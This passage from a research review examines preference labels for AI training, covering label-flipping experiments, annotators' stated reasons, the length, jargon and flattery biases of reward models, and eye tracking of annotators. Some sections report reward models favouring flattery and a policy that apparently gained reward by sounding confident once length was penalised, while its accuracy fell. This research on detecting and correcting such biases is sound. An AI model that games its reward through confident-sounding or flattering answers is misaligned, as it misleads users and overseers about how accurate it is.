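Wu's third experiment tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the HH-RLHF training pairs, then trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion). Wu tested both on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. The margin is how far, on average, a model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher.

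According to curves fitted to the results, flipping 16 percent of the labels halved DeBERTa's margin, and flipping 33 percent halved Gemma's. Accuracy fell much less, with DeBERTa losing 0.9 percentage points when 10 percent of labels were flipped and 4.5 points at 30 percent. It fell to chance only at 50 percent.

Wu presents the gap between the two measures as a hidden failure, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts most of it. If a share p of annotators prefers one response and a random share s of labels is flipped, the recorded share becomes

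$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p)$$

Suppose 69 percent of annotators prefer the slow introduction, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.8. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the recorded share falls to 59.5 percent and the score difference falls by more than half, to 0.38. The slow introduction still scores higher, so accuracy is unchanged. With enough data, the order stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

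If a reward model fitted its labels perfectly, flipping a quarter of them would reduce its margin by at least half. Gemma's margin halved only when a larger share was flipped. This must have another cause, possibly that Gemma was trained on the data only once and did not fit it fully.

Flipped labels do some damage because training data are limited. With 10 percent of labels flipped, DeBERTa reversed its ranking of 11.3 percent of the test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1 percent of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2 percent from wrong to right. Most of the reversed pairs were probably close calls. The models also relied more on length, whose correlation with the score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 with 30 percent of labels flipped.

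Wu also tested using such a model to pick the best of several responses, a method called best-of-N. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and the DeBERTa or Gemma scorer picked the one it scored highest among the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. A reward model trained on unflipped labels then graded the picks. Choosing among more responses helped less as more labels were flipped, and did not help when 50 percent were flipped.

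The loss at 50 percent was inevitable because those labels contain no information about which response people preferred. Wu also warns that selection looked successful even with the worst reward models, because their scores rose as N grew. This can happen even with random scores, since the highest of 64 scores can never be lower than the highest of the first 32. A developer should therefore not judge a reward model by the scores it gives to its own picks.

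Flipping the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest margins did far more harm than flipping those on the 30 percent with the largest. Wu considers this especially worrying because choice blindness is more common when preferences are weak. The evidence for this link comes from the language models, and Wu counted a model's preference as weak whenever it disagreed with the human label, even though a model can disagree with an annotator and still have a strong preference.

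No annotator produced the flipped labels. Wu added them to HH-RLHF, which already contained real annotator errors. Asking people to choose again, as in the small repeat study described earlier, gives a better estimate of real errors.

### Written reasons

People are sometimes much better at explaining their choices than the swap experiments suggest. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. Participants then estimated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these estimates with weights calculated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Participants were also more accurate than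 observers who had seen all their choices, so they knew something that their behaviour did not reveal.

These findings are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's account, because size and traffic are obvious and plausible reasons to choose a home. The task was also easier than an annotator's, because the researchers had already divided each option into named attributes. Annotators have to identify attributes such as accuracy, caution and length themselves.

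NVIDIA has tested whether written reasons improve a reward model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released further data that annotators had recorded while rating the HelpSteer2 responses: which response they preferred, how strongly, and why. They trained reward models on different parts of this data, all starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs in which the better response is known.

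| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Ratings of five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Choices | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted choices | 93.7 |
| Choices, given as a text answer | 90.0 |
| Written reasons followed by the choice, as text | 88.1 |

Comparing the last two rows is the fairest test of the reasons, because both models answered in text. Learning to write the annotators' reasons lowered the score by 1.9 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can work out why a response is better more effectively on its own than by copying people's explanations. That would fit the introspection research, but the breakdown by category points to a simpler cause. Learning the reasons raised the score slightly on difficult chat questions, from 80.0 to 82.2, and lowered it most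 on maths and code, from 90.9 to 84.9. The training data were general conversations, so the reasons may have transferred badly to other subjects.

Asking annotators how strong their preference was worked better. They can answer that question without knowing what caused the preference. The team multiplied the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3 according to the stated strength, which raised the score from 91.5 to 92.7.

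Counting how often annotators mention a feature would also be a poor way to measure its decision weight, meaning how much it affects their choice. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators justified over 40,000 comparisons in one or two sentences each. A reward model trained on the English-language labels was strongly affected by length. It preferred a correct short answer to an incorrect short one 84.6 percent of the time, but to an incorrect long one only 59.8 percent. The model may have learned this from a link between length and quality in the data, so the result does not prove that length swayed the annotators. Even if it did, the number of times they mentioned length would not show how much it mattered.

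In the same project, reward models that wrote a critique before giving a score did better than those that gave only a score, with 84.2 against 82.4 on one benchmark and 75.1 against 73.7 on another. This is weak evidence that human explanations would help, because the models wrote their own critiques and learned by reinforcement which ones led to good scores. They also started from a different model, one already trained to reason, and used over a hundred times as much computation per judgment.

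### Separate ratings

Developers can instead ask annotators to rate particular qualities. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators in the US scored 37,120 responses on the five attributes that HelpSteer2 later reused. Separate ratings seem to avoid the problem of introspection, because annotators describe the response rather than their own minds.

An overall impression can influence every rating. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who behaved either warmly or coldly. Most students who saw the warm version found his accent attractive, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. The students denied that their liking for him had affected their ratings. Those who saw the cold version said the reverse, that his accent had made them like him less. In the same way, an annotator who dislikes a response might mark it down for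 correctness without checking its facts.

The scales can overlap. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues reserved the top correctness score for responses that left out no necessary details, but leaving out such details also makes a response less helpful. This overlap, or annotators' general impression of each response, could explain why five ratings did no better than helpfulness alone. Another possible reason is that RewardBench measures only how often a model picks the better response overall, so predicting verbosity or complexity doesn't improve the score. The gap of 0.6 points is too small to decide between these explanations.

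The model trained on both ratings and choices scored highest. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still agreed on a preference in 45.5 percent of cases.

Annotators' general impressions may affect their answers less when the questions are narrower. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) trained a separate reward model for each category of error, and these models gave rewards throughout a response instead of one score at the end. This worked better than a single overall reward on two text-generation tasks, in both automatic and human evaluations. A second person can check whether a particular sentence contains an error much more easily than whether a response deserves a 3 or a 4 for correctness.

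### Asking what to change

Annotators can also suggest improvements. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), some of the more than 7,000 annotators wrote feedback on responses, and others edited the responses to follow it. NVIDIA used the results to train one model that gives feedback and another that makes edits. A comment is useful for this purpose if it leads to a better response, even if it doesn't reveal what drove the annotator's original judgment.

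CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked four annotators for more precise comments. The annotators compared pairs of long responses, marked the passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons from a list. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9 percent longer than a plain comparison, probably because reading two long responses takes most of the time. A small Llama model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite produced a new preference pair, with the new version of the response as the chosen one and the previous version as the rejected one.

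Annotators preferred the resulting model to one trained on ordinary comparisons. Its Elo rating, a measure of how often it wins, was 1634 against 1465, which implies a win rate of about 73 percent. Training on only the original and the final rewrite gave 1612, so most of the gain did not depend on the intermediate steps. But the evidence is thin. It comes from 263 human comparisons on 40 prompts, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 169-point difference runs from 4 to 247 points.

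It is also unclear how much the marks contributed. The models trained on rewrites had an extra round of training on the improved responses, but the comparison model did not. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test letting Llama choose the passages to rewrite without human help, so some of the benefit may come from the rewriting itself.

Annotators agreed moderately about which response was better, but hardly at all about which exact passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that preferences vary, and point out that people who missed a passage might still agree with someone else's objection to it. Showing annotators one another's marks would test whether they do agree. Having them mark the same response again after a few weeks would show whether each person's marks are stable, and an eye tracker could at least check whether they had read the passages they left unmarked.

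## Which features of a response the labels reward

Researchers can also look for patterns across thousands of labels, without asking annotators for reasons. If people usually choose the response with a numbered list, they may like lists, or they may like something that tends to come with lists. We cannot tell which from the labels alone, because two responses nearly always differ in many ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the problem with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Brown has small classes and comes earlier in the alphabet, and we can tell which mattered only from background knowledge.

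### Measuring features chosen in advance

The simplest method is to measure some features of each response and test which of them predict people's judgments. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, did this with 29,347 PRISM responses that 1,396 participants had scored from 1 to 100. They measured twelve features and fitted this equation:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_c + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \mu_m + \pi_p + \varepsilon$$

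Here α_c is a baseline for each conversation, so the equation compares only responses that one person scored for the same prompt. Each x_k is a feature and β_k is its effect. The terms μ_m and π_p adjust for which model generated the response and where it appeared on the screen, and ε is what remains unexplained.

Length had the largest effect. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. Relevance to the prompt added 3.69 points and lists and headings added 1.93, while refusals and reminders that the model is an AI lowered the score by 2.14. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference. Adding all twelve features raised the share of variance explained from 19.5 to 25.6 percent, so most of the variation in scores remained unexplained.

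Other datasets also favour length, but to different degrees. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports a strength of 0.34 for verbosity in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in votes from Chatbot Arena. A positive number means the labels favour the trait. Politeness scored about 0.15 in MultiPref and PRISM but close to zero in the Arena votes.

### Why a link with length proves little

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2024) drew attention to the correlation between response length and preference labels. This correlation can arise even if no annotator cares about length.

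Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of answers about introducing a dog to a cat. In each pair, one answer is more thorough because it also covers warning signs and when to call a vet. Annotators ignore length and choose the more thorough answer 75 percent of the time. The extra material usually takes more words, so the more thorough answer is also the longer one in 80 pairs. Annotators therefore choose the longer answer in 60 of those 80 pairs and in 5 of the other 20, or 65 percent of the time overall. A researcher who measured only length would conclude that annotators like long answers.

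Measuring thoroughness as well would expose the mistake, because the longer answer wins only a quarter of the time when it is less thorough. But thoroughness is hard to measure, and a regression can attribute to length anything the measure misses. Chen and colleagues tried to measure how informative a response was by counting numbers and names per 100 words. That count was almost unrelated to how factual and informative participants found the response, whereas length was one of the best predictors of their judgments.

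A matched-pair test changes one feature and keeps the others fixed. A researcher could pad the thorough answer to twice its length with repetition, then ask people to choose between the two versions. The annotators in the example would choose each version half the time. If they favoured the padded one, length would be influencing them. The researcher could also add the advice about warning signs and trim words elsewhere to keep the length the same. The annotators would then choose the fuller answer 75 percent of the time.

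*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness in this way. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

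On average, people were slightly less likely to choose the exaggerated versions, with a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choices. Reward models were more likely to choose them, with a correlation of 0.36. Both tended to choose the structured versions with lists, at about the same rate.

The results for jargon show that ordinary labels can be misleading. In a sample of the reward models' training data, the response with jargon beat one without it 54.4 percent of the time, but jargon correlated less with people's choices in the edited pairs. People choosing between ordinary responses may therefore have been rewarding something that accompanies jargon, such as expertise or detail, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon.

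The edits for length isolate the feature being tested less well. In one published example, the longer version replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification", so anyone who rejected it may have disliked the jargon. The edits also add only padding, whereas most long answers contain more information. Chen and colleagues found better evidence that people care about length itself, or at least about the amount of detail. Participants gave length less weight in later conversations if they had asked for shorter answers in earlier ones, and more weight if they had asked for longer answers.

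### Letting a program propose the features

Researchers who choose the features in advance can find only what they thought to measure. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features at a time. They applied it to seven preference datasets. One of these, Community Alignment, includes a request for outfit ideas for a formal event. One response suggests a black tuxedo, and the other recommends renting or buying second-hand to be sustainable. The method turns many such pairs into a statement about annotators in five steps:

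1. An embedding model converts each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. The result represents how the two responses differ.
2. The autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair. The sign of a feature indicates which response has more of it.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what separates the responses. Here it wrote that one response "emphasizes sustainability & eco-friendly options".
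4. A smaller model receives only that description and marks which response fits it better in 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if these marks correlate with the feature's values.
5. A logistic regression estimates how the feature affects the choice when length is held constant.

For the last step, the probability that annotators choose response A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

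where z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are numbers estimated from the labels. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, which for sustainability was −34 percentage points. Since they shuffled the order of the responses, this means that the response emphasising sustainability won about 33 percent of the time and the other response about 67 percent.

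The examples suggest that these annotators disfavour responses that raise sustainability when nobody asked about it. People who asked about formal clothes, building a website or the growth of remote work got an answer about the environment. A general dislike of environmentalism is less likely, because three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to mark down the subject everywhere, including in answers to people who want to reduce their emissions.

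The described features predict choices fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.67 on average across the datasets, compared with 0.77 for a trained reward model. The gap was larger on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where the features scored 0.59 and the reward model 0.79, so the descriptions left out most of what the reward model had learned from that data.

Language models can also propose features by reading the pairs directly. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) does this to compress a dataset into a short list of written principles. Movva and colleagues compared their own method's top ten features with the top ten principles on each of five datasets. Of the 50 from each method, 43 of their features helped to predict choices, compared with 28 of the principles. The principles tended to be broad, such as creativity and clarity, and missed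 the formatting and safety effects in the Arena votes. Wojtowicz and colleagues asked a model for reasons to choose each option and condensed the reasons into named dimensions. These dimensions covered about 14 to 17 percent of the variation between options for films, wines and moral dilemmas, but only 6 percent for chatbot responses, which differ in more ways.

A preference for a feature can also come from the reward model rather than the annotators. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds an autoencoder into a reward model, so that each score is a weighted sum of features. The weights explain the score, but as the jargon result shows, a reward model may give a feature more weight than people do.

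### The same feature with opposite signs

Movva and colleagues found that most preferences were specific to one dataset. The table gives some of the changes in win rate, controlling for length. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between two models' answers. The Reddit labels come from comparing comments' upvotes.

| Feature of the response | Dataset | Change in win rate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
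| Headings, lists and bold text | LMArena | +19 |
| Prose instead of a list | Community Alignment | −48 |
| Refusing the request | LMArena | −31 |
| Engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| Informal language or slang | Reddit | +7 |
| Neutral, formal tone | PRISM | +9 |
| A definitive answer | Reddit | +8 |
| Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | PRISM | −8 |

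The researchers compared the datasets directly by having a language model mark the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena and hurt it in HH-RLHF. A critical stance helped on Reddit and hurt in Community Alignment. Developers often mix several datasets to train one model, so these effects could partly cancel out.

When a feature has opposite signs in two datasets, the people who labeled them did not necessarily have different values. LMArena visitors vote on answers to their own requests, and someone who has asked for explicit fiction is unlikely to vote for a refusal. In HH-RLHF, the penalty for harmful answers comes largely from Anthropic's instructions to pick out the more harmful response. PRISM encouraged participants to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion, where they may want more balance than they would from advice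 on Reddit. They also penalized a response by 14 points for declining to give any opinion on a controversial topic.

Preferences differ within a dataset too. Lists were very popular in Community Alignment, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of its annotators preferred prose. A single reward model trained on everyone's labels would learn to score lists higher, even for those annotators.

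### The values in HH-RLHF

Labels can reveal a preference only if the two responses differ in the relevant way. If both responses in every pair take a secular view, for example, the labels can't show whether annotators prefer a religious one. Movva and colleagues therefore separate the preferences that a dataset could measure from those that its annotators expressed. The responses in PRISM came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Those in Community Alignment came from one model prompted to give answers with diverse values, and they differed more in substance.

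In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) studied which human values appear in HH-RLHF. Five researchers read 6,501 items and assigned each one a value from a list based on work in philosophy and ethics.

| Value | Share of items |
| --- | --- |
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
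| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

Obi and colleagues applied the categories consistently, with an agreement of 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they analysed both chosen and rejected responses, so their percentages reflect what the conversations are about more than what annotators favoured. A question about a recipe would probably count as information seeking whichever answer the annotator chose. To find out which values the labels reward, one would have to compare the chosen responses with the rejected ones. The low share for justice suggests that a reward model trained on this data has few examples of justice to learn from.

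### Agreement, confidence and missed errors

Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024) that people prefer responses that agree with them. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a weaker effect using matched pairs, each with a neutral and a flattering reply to the same opinion. People chose the flattering reply about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time. The flattery was heavy-handed, praising the user's "insightful question", so people may still reward subtler agreement. Replacing human annotators with AI judges seems likely to reward blatant flattery more.

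Confidence is harder for annotators to discount, because they must know the answer to tell whether it is justified. Hosking and colleagues found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024) that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. Movva and colleagues have since found that responses lost 14 points in HH-RLHF and 10 in PRISM for expressing uncertainty, and 21 in LMArena for cautious, noncommittal wording. Some of those responses were probably just unhelpful, but a model trained on such labels could learn to invent a figure for how many homes with several pets have trouble rather than admit that it has none.

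Length may also make a response look accurate. In PRISM, people rated longer responses as more factual and informative. But a single survey question covered both qualities, and a longer response may be more informative without being more accurate.

None of these methods can count the factual errors that annotators miss. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. Disagreement between annotators may reveal an error that only some of them noticed, but not one that they all missed.

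Annotators with little time or expertise probably often prefer responses that contain errors, as Anthropic's annotators did with responses that contained dead links. Bharadwaj and colleagues told participants to expect their study to take three to four minutes, including writing a justification. That is enough time to notice flattery or a list, but not to check an unfamiliar medical claim.

### Correcting the labels and the reward model

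Developers who find an unwanted preference can change the labels that cause it. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena labels in which visitors had most clearly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the original labels picked the safe answer in 8.9 percent of a benchmark's safety questions, below the 25 percent expected by chance. When trained with the reversed labels, it picked the safe answer 46.2 percent of the time, and its results on other subjects did not measurably change. The reversed labels record the researchers' judgment of what the model should do rather than the visitors' preferences.

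Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature. This reduced reward models' rate of disagreement with the human majority from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points, while for length it fell by only 3.4 points. Disagreement over lists rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent, because people like lists and the extra pairs had trained the models not to favor them.

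Penalising length directly can have larger side effects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for every token from the reward. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Neither figure changed when they trained without the penalty, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady.

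Lamparth and colleagues argue that once the policy could no longer gain reward through length, it gained reward by sounding confident. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. But the policy also had fewer words in which to work out an answer, which could have lowered accuracy regardless of what the reward model favored. The experiment used one policy and one reward model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

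They also tested a published correction that adjusts reward scores for length after training. Across all responses to the AlpacaEval benchmark, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models gave shorter answers higher scores after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whether that had favoured long or short answers. Reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt, so the second result matters more. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and concluded that none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

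Adjusting for length or tone will not correct for errors that annotators failed to notice. Expert annotators should catch more of these errors, but their rate of agreement with other annotators does not show who is right when they disagree. A developer could test how often each group catches errors by planting a known error in one of two identical responses, then giving such pairs to experts and non-experts under different time limits.

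## What eye movements show when people judge AI outputs

An annotator who prefers a response with an invented statistic may have read and believed the statistic, or may have skipped that sentence. The preference label is the same in both cases. An eye tracker can often distinguish them, because it records where a person is looking many times a second. Using the recording to infer what the person liked is much harder.

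### From samples to fixations

Most eye trackers film the eyes and estimate where on the screen the person is looking. Each estimate, called a sample, contains a time, a horizontal and vertical position, and a code for whether the tracker detected the eyes properly. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) had 24 people judge chatbot responses while a tracker took 60 samples a second. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) had 30 people compare AI-generated images while a tracker took 250 samples a second.

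When people read, their eyes stop for a fraction of a second (a fixation), then jump to another spot (a saccade). They take in the text only during fixations. Software identifies fixations by finding runs of gaze samples that lie close together. Papadopoulos and colleagues required the samples to stay within one degree of visual angle, about a centimetre on a screen 60 cm away, for at least 100 milliseconds.

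At 250 samples a second, 100 milliseconds contain 25 samples. The program checks whether the first 25 fit within the limit. If they do, it keeps adding samples until one falls too far away, and the fixation ends there. If they don't, it drops the earliest sample and checks again. At 60 samples a second, the same period contains only six samples, so the program measures the start and end of each fixation less exactly.

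### Measures for each word

Suppose an annotator reads "About 70 percent of homes have trouble" and makes eight fixations.

| Fixation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word | About | percent | 70 | percent | homes | trouble | percent | trouble |
| Milliseconds | 180 | 240 | 210 | 190 | 220 | 260 | 150 | 200 |

The annotator jumped over "70", went back to it, carried on to the end, and then checked "percent" once more. Reading researchers would summarise this with four measures for each word:

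- First fixation duration is the length of the first fixation on the word. For "percent" it is 240 ms.
- The number of fixations on "percent" is three.
- Total reading time (TRT) is the sum of all fixations on the word: 240 + 190 + 150 = 580 ms.
- Go-past time runs from the first fixation on the word until the eyes move past it to the right, and includes any time spent on earlier words. For "percent" it is 240 + 210 + 190 = 640 ms.

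| Word | First fixation (ms) | Fixations | TRT (ms) | Go-past time (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| percent | 240 | 3 | 580 | 640 |
| of | – | 0 | 0 | – |
| homes | 220 | 1 | 220 | 220 |
| trouble | 260 | 2 | 460 | 610 |

The duration of the first fixation mostly reflects how easily the reader recognises the word. Total reading time (TRT) also reflects the later work of fitting the word into the sentence. Go-past time is useful because it counts the 210 ms spent rereading "70" as part of the time for "percent", the word that prompted the rereading.

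Averages of these measures can be misleading unless the reader knows whether they include skipped words. In the OASST-ETC study, people skipped 51 percent of the words and made 0.78 fixations per word. Their first fixations averaged 0.34 seconds, and their TRT averaged 0.53 seconds. These figures are consistent only if the average TRT leaves out skipped words. People made about 1.6 fixations on each word they looked at, and 1.6 fixations of 0.34 seconds last 0.54 seconds. With skipped words included, people spent only about 0.27 seconds per word. Someone who skims half a response and studies the other half can therefore have a high average TRT.

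### Calibration and drift

Eyes differ, so each session starts with a calibration in which the person looks at dots in known positions. Papadopoulos and colleagues calibrated with nine dots, then measured an average error of 0.76 degrees, or about 8 mm on the screen, at seven other positions. An error of this size hardly matters for telling which of two large images someone is looking at, but it matters a good deal for text. *Effects of Normative Aging on Eye Movements during Reading* reports that a degree covers only three or four letters at a normal reading distance. Lines of text can also be just 8 mm apart.

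Lopez-Cardona and colleagues calibrated the eye tracker with five dots and also had people look at a cross before each response. If the recorded gaze missed the cross, the researchers shifted the later fixations by the same amount, but only when this brought them closer to the words on average. They then assigned each fixation to the nearest word.

The recorded position can also slide up or down during reading, which makes fixations appear on the wrong line. This is called vertical drift. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues assumed it had occurred whenever a fixation landed further right than the previous one but on a different line, and they moved the fixation back to the previous fixation's line. This rule suits people who read every line from left to right, but it would misplace the fixations of someone who skims diagonally down the page, as hurried annotators probably do quite often. Webcams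 are even less precise, so *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) used large type and wide line spacing.

### Words people read without looking at them

A reader who never fixates on "of" has probably still read it, because people pick up useful information from beyond the point they fixate on. Vision is sharp only within about one degree on each side of that point, but readers can also use what they see further along the line. The region that gives them useful information is called the perceptual span.

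Researchers measure the perceptual span by hiding all the text except a small window that moves with the eyes. They widen the window until the person reads as well as usual. George McConkie and Keith Rayner found this way that skilled readers of English need to see about four letters to the left of the fixation and 15 to the right, as *Enhanced near‑foveal sensitivity in older Chinese readers* recounts. The span varies a lot between people. *Correlational analysis of distinct contributions and overlaps* reports an average of about nine letters in total across 30 readers, with a range from 2 to 18.

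The perceptual span does not extend to neighbouring lines, according to *Visuospatial, oculomotor, and executive reading skills evolve in elementary school*, so an annotator who makes no fixations on a three-line paragraph almost certainly did not read it. A single skipped word is very little evidence that the annotator missed that word. Eye tracking is thus much better at showing that someone ignored a passage than at showing which words they took in.

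### What a long look means

Researchers usually interpret these measures by assuming that the eyes stay on a word for as long as the mind is processing it, as the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter did in *A Theory of Reading* (1980). Work on annotators, such as *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), still cites their theory. The assumption is only roughly true, because readers begin to process the next word before their eyes reach it and sometimes stare at a line while thinking about something else.

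A long look at a word shows at most that the reader was processing it, not why this took so long. The annotator who spent 580 ms on "percent" may have found the statistic interesting, struggled with the sentence, or suspected that the number was made up. The long look counts in the response's favour in the first case, but probably counts against it in the other two.

Some developers treat the same signal purely as a sign of difficulty. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) describes an AI reading assistant that uses gaze to infer which parts of a text a person needs help with. Participants rated its analysis of their reading as more accurate than one made without gaze, with average ratings of 5.50 and 4.31. When they compared two summaries, 23 of 36 preferred the one based on gaze, a margin that could be due to chance. Gaze data made no difference to the accuracy ratings on difficult paragraphs,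 perhaps because the text alone was enough to predict where readers would struggle. The support for reading long looks as difficulty is modest because participants were judging how accurate the analysis seemed to them.

### The gaze cascade

Shortly before people report a choice between two things shown side by side, they tend to look more at the one they will choose. In *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference* (2003), Shinsuke Shimojo and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. People looked at both faces about equally at first, then more and more at the face they were about to choose. The researchers called this pattern the gaze cascade.

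Shimojo and colleagues proposed a feedback loop in which people look at what they like and come to like it more by looking. To test the second half of the loop, they showed two faces alternately, one for 900 ms at a time and the other for 300 ms. According to *Eye Movements in Risky Choice*, this shifted preferences towards the face shown for longer by about 10 percent, but only if people had to move their eyes to see it.

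Later researchers found the same cascade in tasks that don't involve liking. *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias* reviews several of these studies, including one in which people who were picking the item they did not want looked longer at that item. *Gaze Bias in Preference Judgments by Younger and Older Adults* describes one explanation, that people spend more time on whatever information is relevant to the decision. *The Tell-Tale Look* describes the disagreement as one over whether gaze shows what people like or what they plan to choose.

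Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020) separated the two with a snack experiment in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*. First, 31 hungry people said how much they would pay for each snack. They then picked the snack they would rather eat in some trials and the one they would rather avoid in others. They looked longer at the more valuable snack when choosing what to eat, and at the less valuable one when choosing what to avoid. Another 32 people compared circles full of dots, and looked longer at the fuller circle when asked which had more dots and at the emptier one when asked which had fewer.

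The last look before a choice usually falls on the chosen option, which could have produced the whole pattern. Sepulveda and colleagues therefore removed the last two fixations from every trial and found the same result. This is good evidence that people's gaze depends on their task well before they choose, and that a long look doesn't by itself mean liking.

### Whether looking changes the choice

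The best-known theory in which gaze influences choice is the attentional drift-diffusion model. It assumes that a person adds up noisy evidence for each option, and that whatever they are not looking at counts for less. While they look at the left option, the running total x changes at each moment by

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + d\,(r_{\text{left}} - \theta\, r_{\text{right}}) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here r is the person's rating of each option, d sets the speed, θ is a discount between 0 and 1, and ε is random noise. When the person looks at the right option, the discount applies to the left option instead. They choose left if the total reaches 1 and right if it reaches −1.

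In food-choice data, θ was estimated at about 0.3, so the snack people aren't looking at loses 70 percent of its value. Suppose someone rated the left snack 4 and the right one 6. While they look right, the evidence is 0.3 × 4 − 6 = −4.8, which strongly favours the right snack. While they look left, it is 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 2.2, which favours the left one. Looking at the lower-rated snack for long enough could therefore lead them to choose it.

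*Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) tested two consequences of this model on data from earlier food-choice studies. If looking multiplies value, the last look should matter more when both snacks are very appealing. In the model, the evidence favours the snack in view by 5.6 when both are rated 8, but by only 1.4 when both are rated 2. The researchers found no such increase. The model also implies that people who choose the snack they had rated lower must have looked at it for especially long, but they had not.

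Zylberberg and colleagues propose that much of the link between gaze and choice arises after the decision. In their account, a person settles on a snack, looks at it about a third of a second later, and presses the key shortly afterwards. Each person's eyes jump suddenly, but the jumps happen at different times, so the average over many trials looks like a gradual cascade. One finding that supports this is that gaze kept shifting towards the chosen snack in the 200 ms after the key press, when looking could no longer have affected the choice.

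People looked at the snack they chose for longer than the account can explain. It also doesn't explain why, in trials with only two or three looks, a longer first look made people more likely to choose the snack they had seen first. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that gaze reflects both the process of deciding and what happens after the decision. Their data all come from snack choices, and comparing two long texts may work differently.

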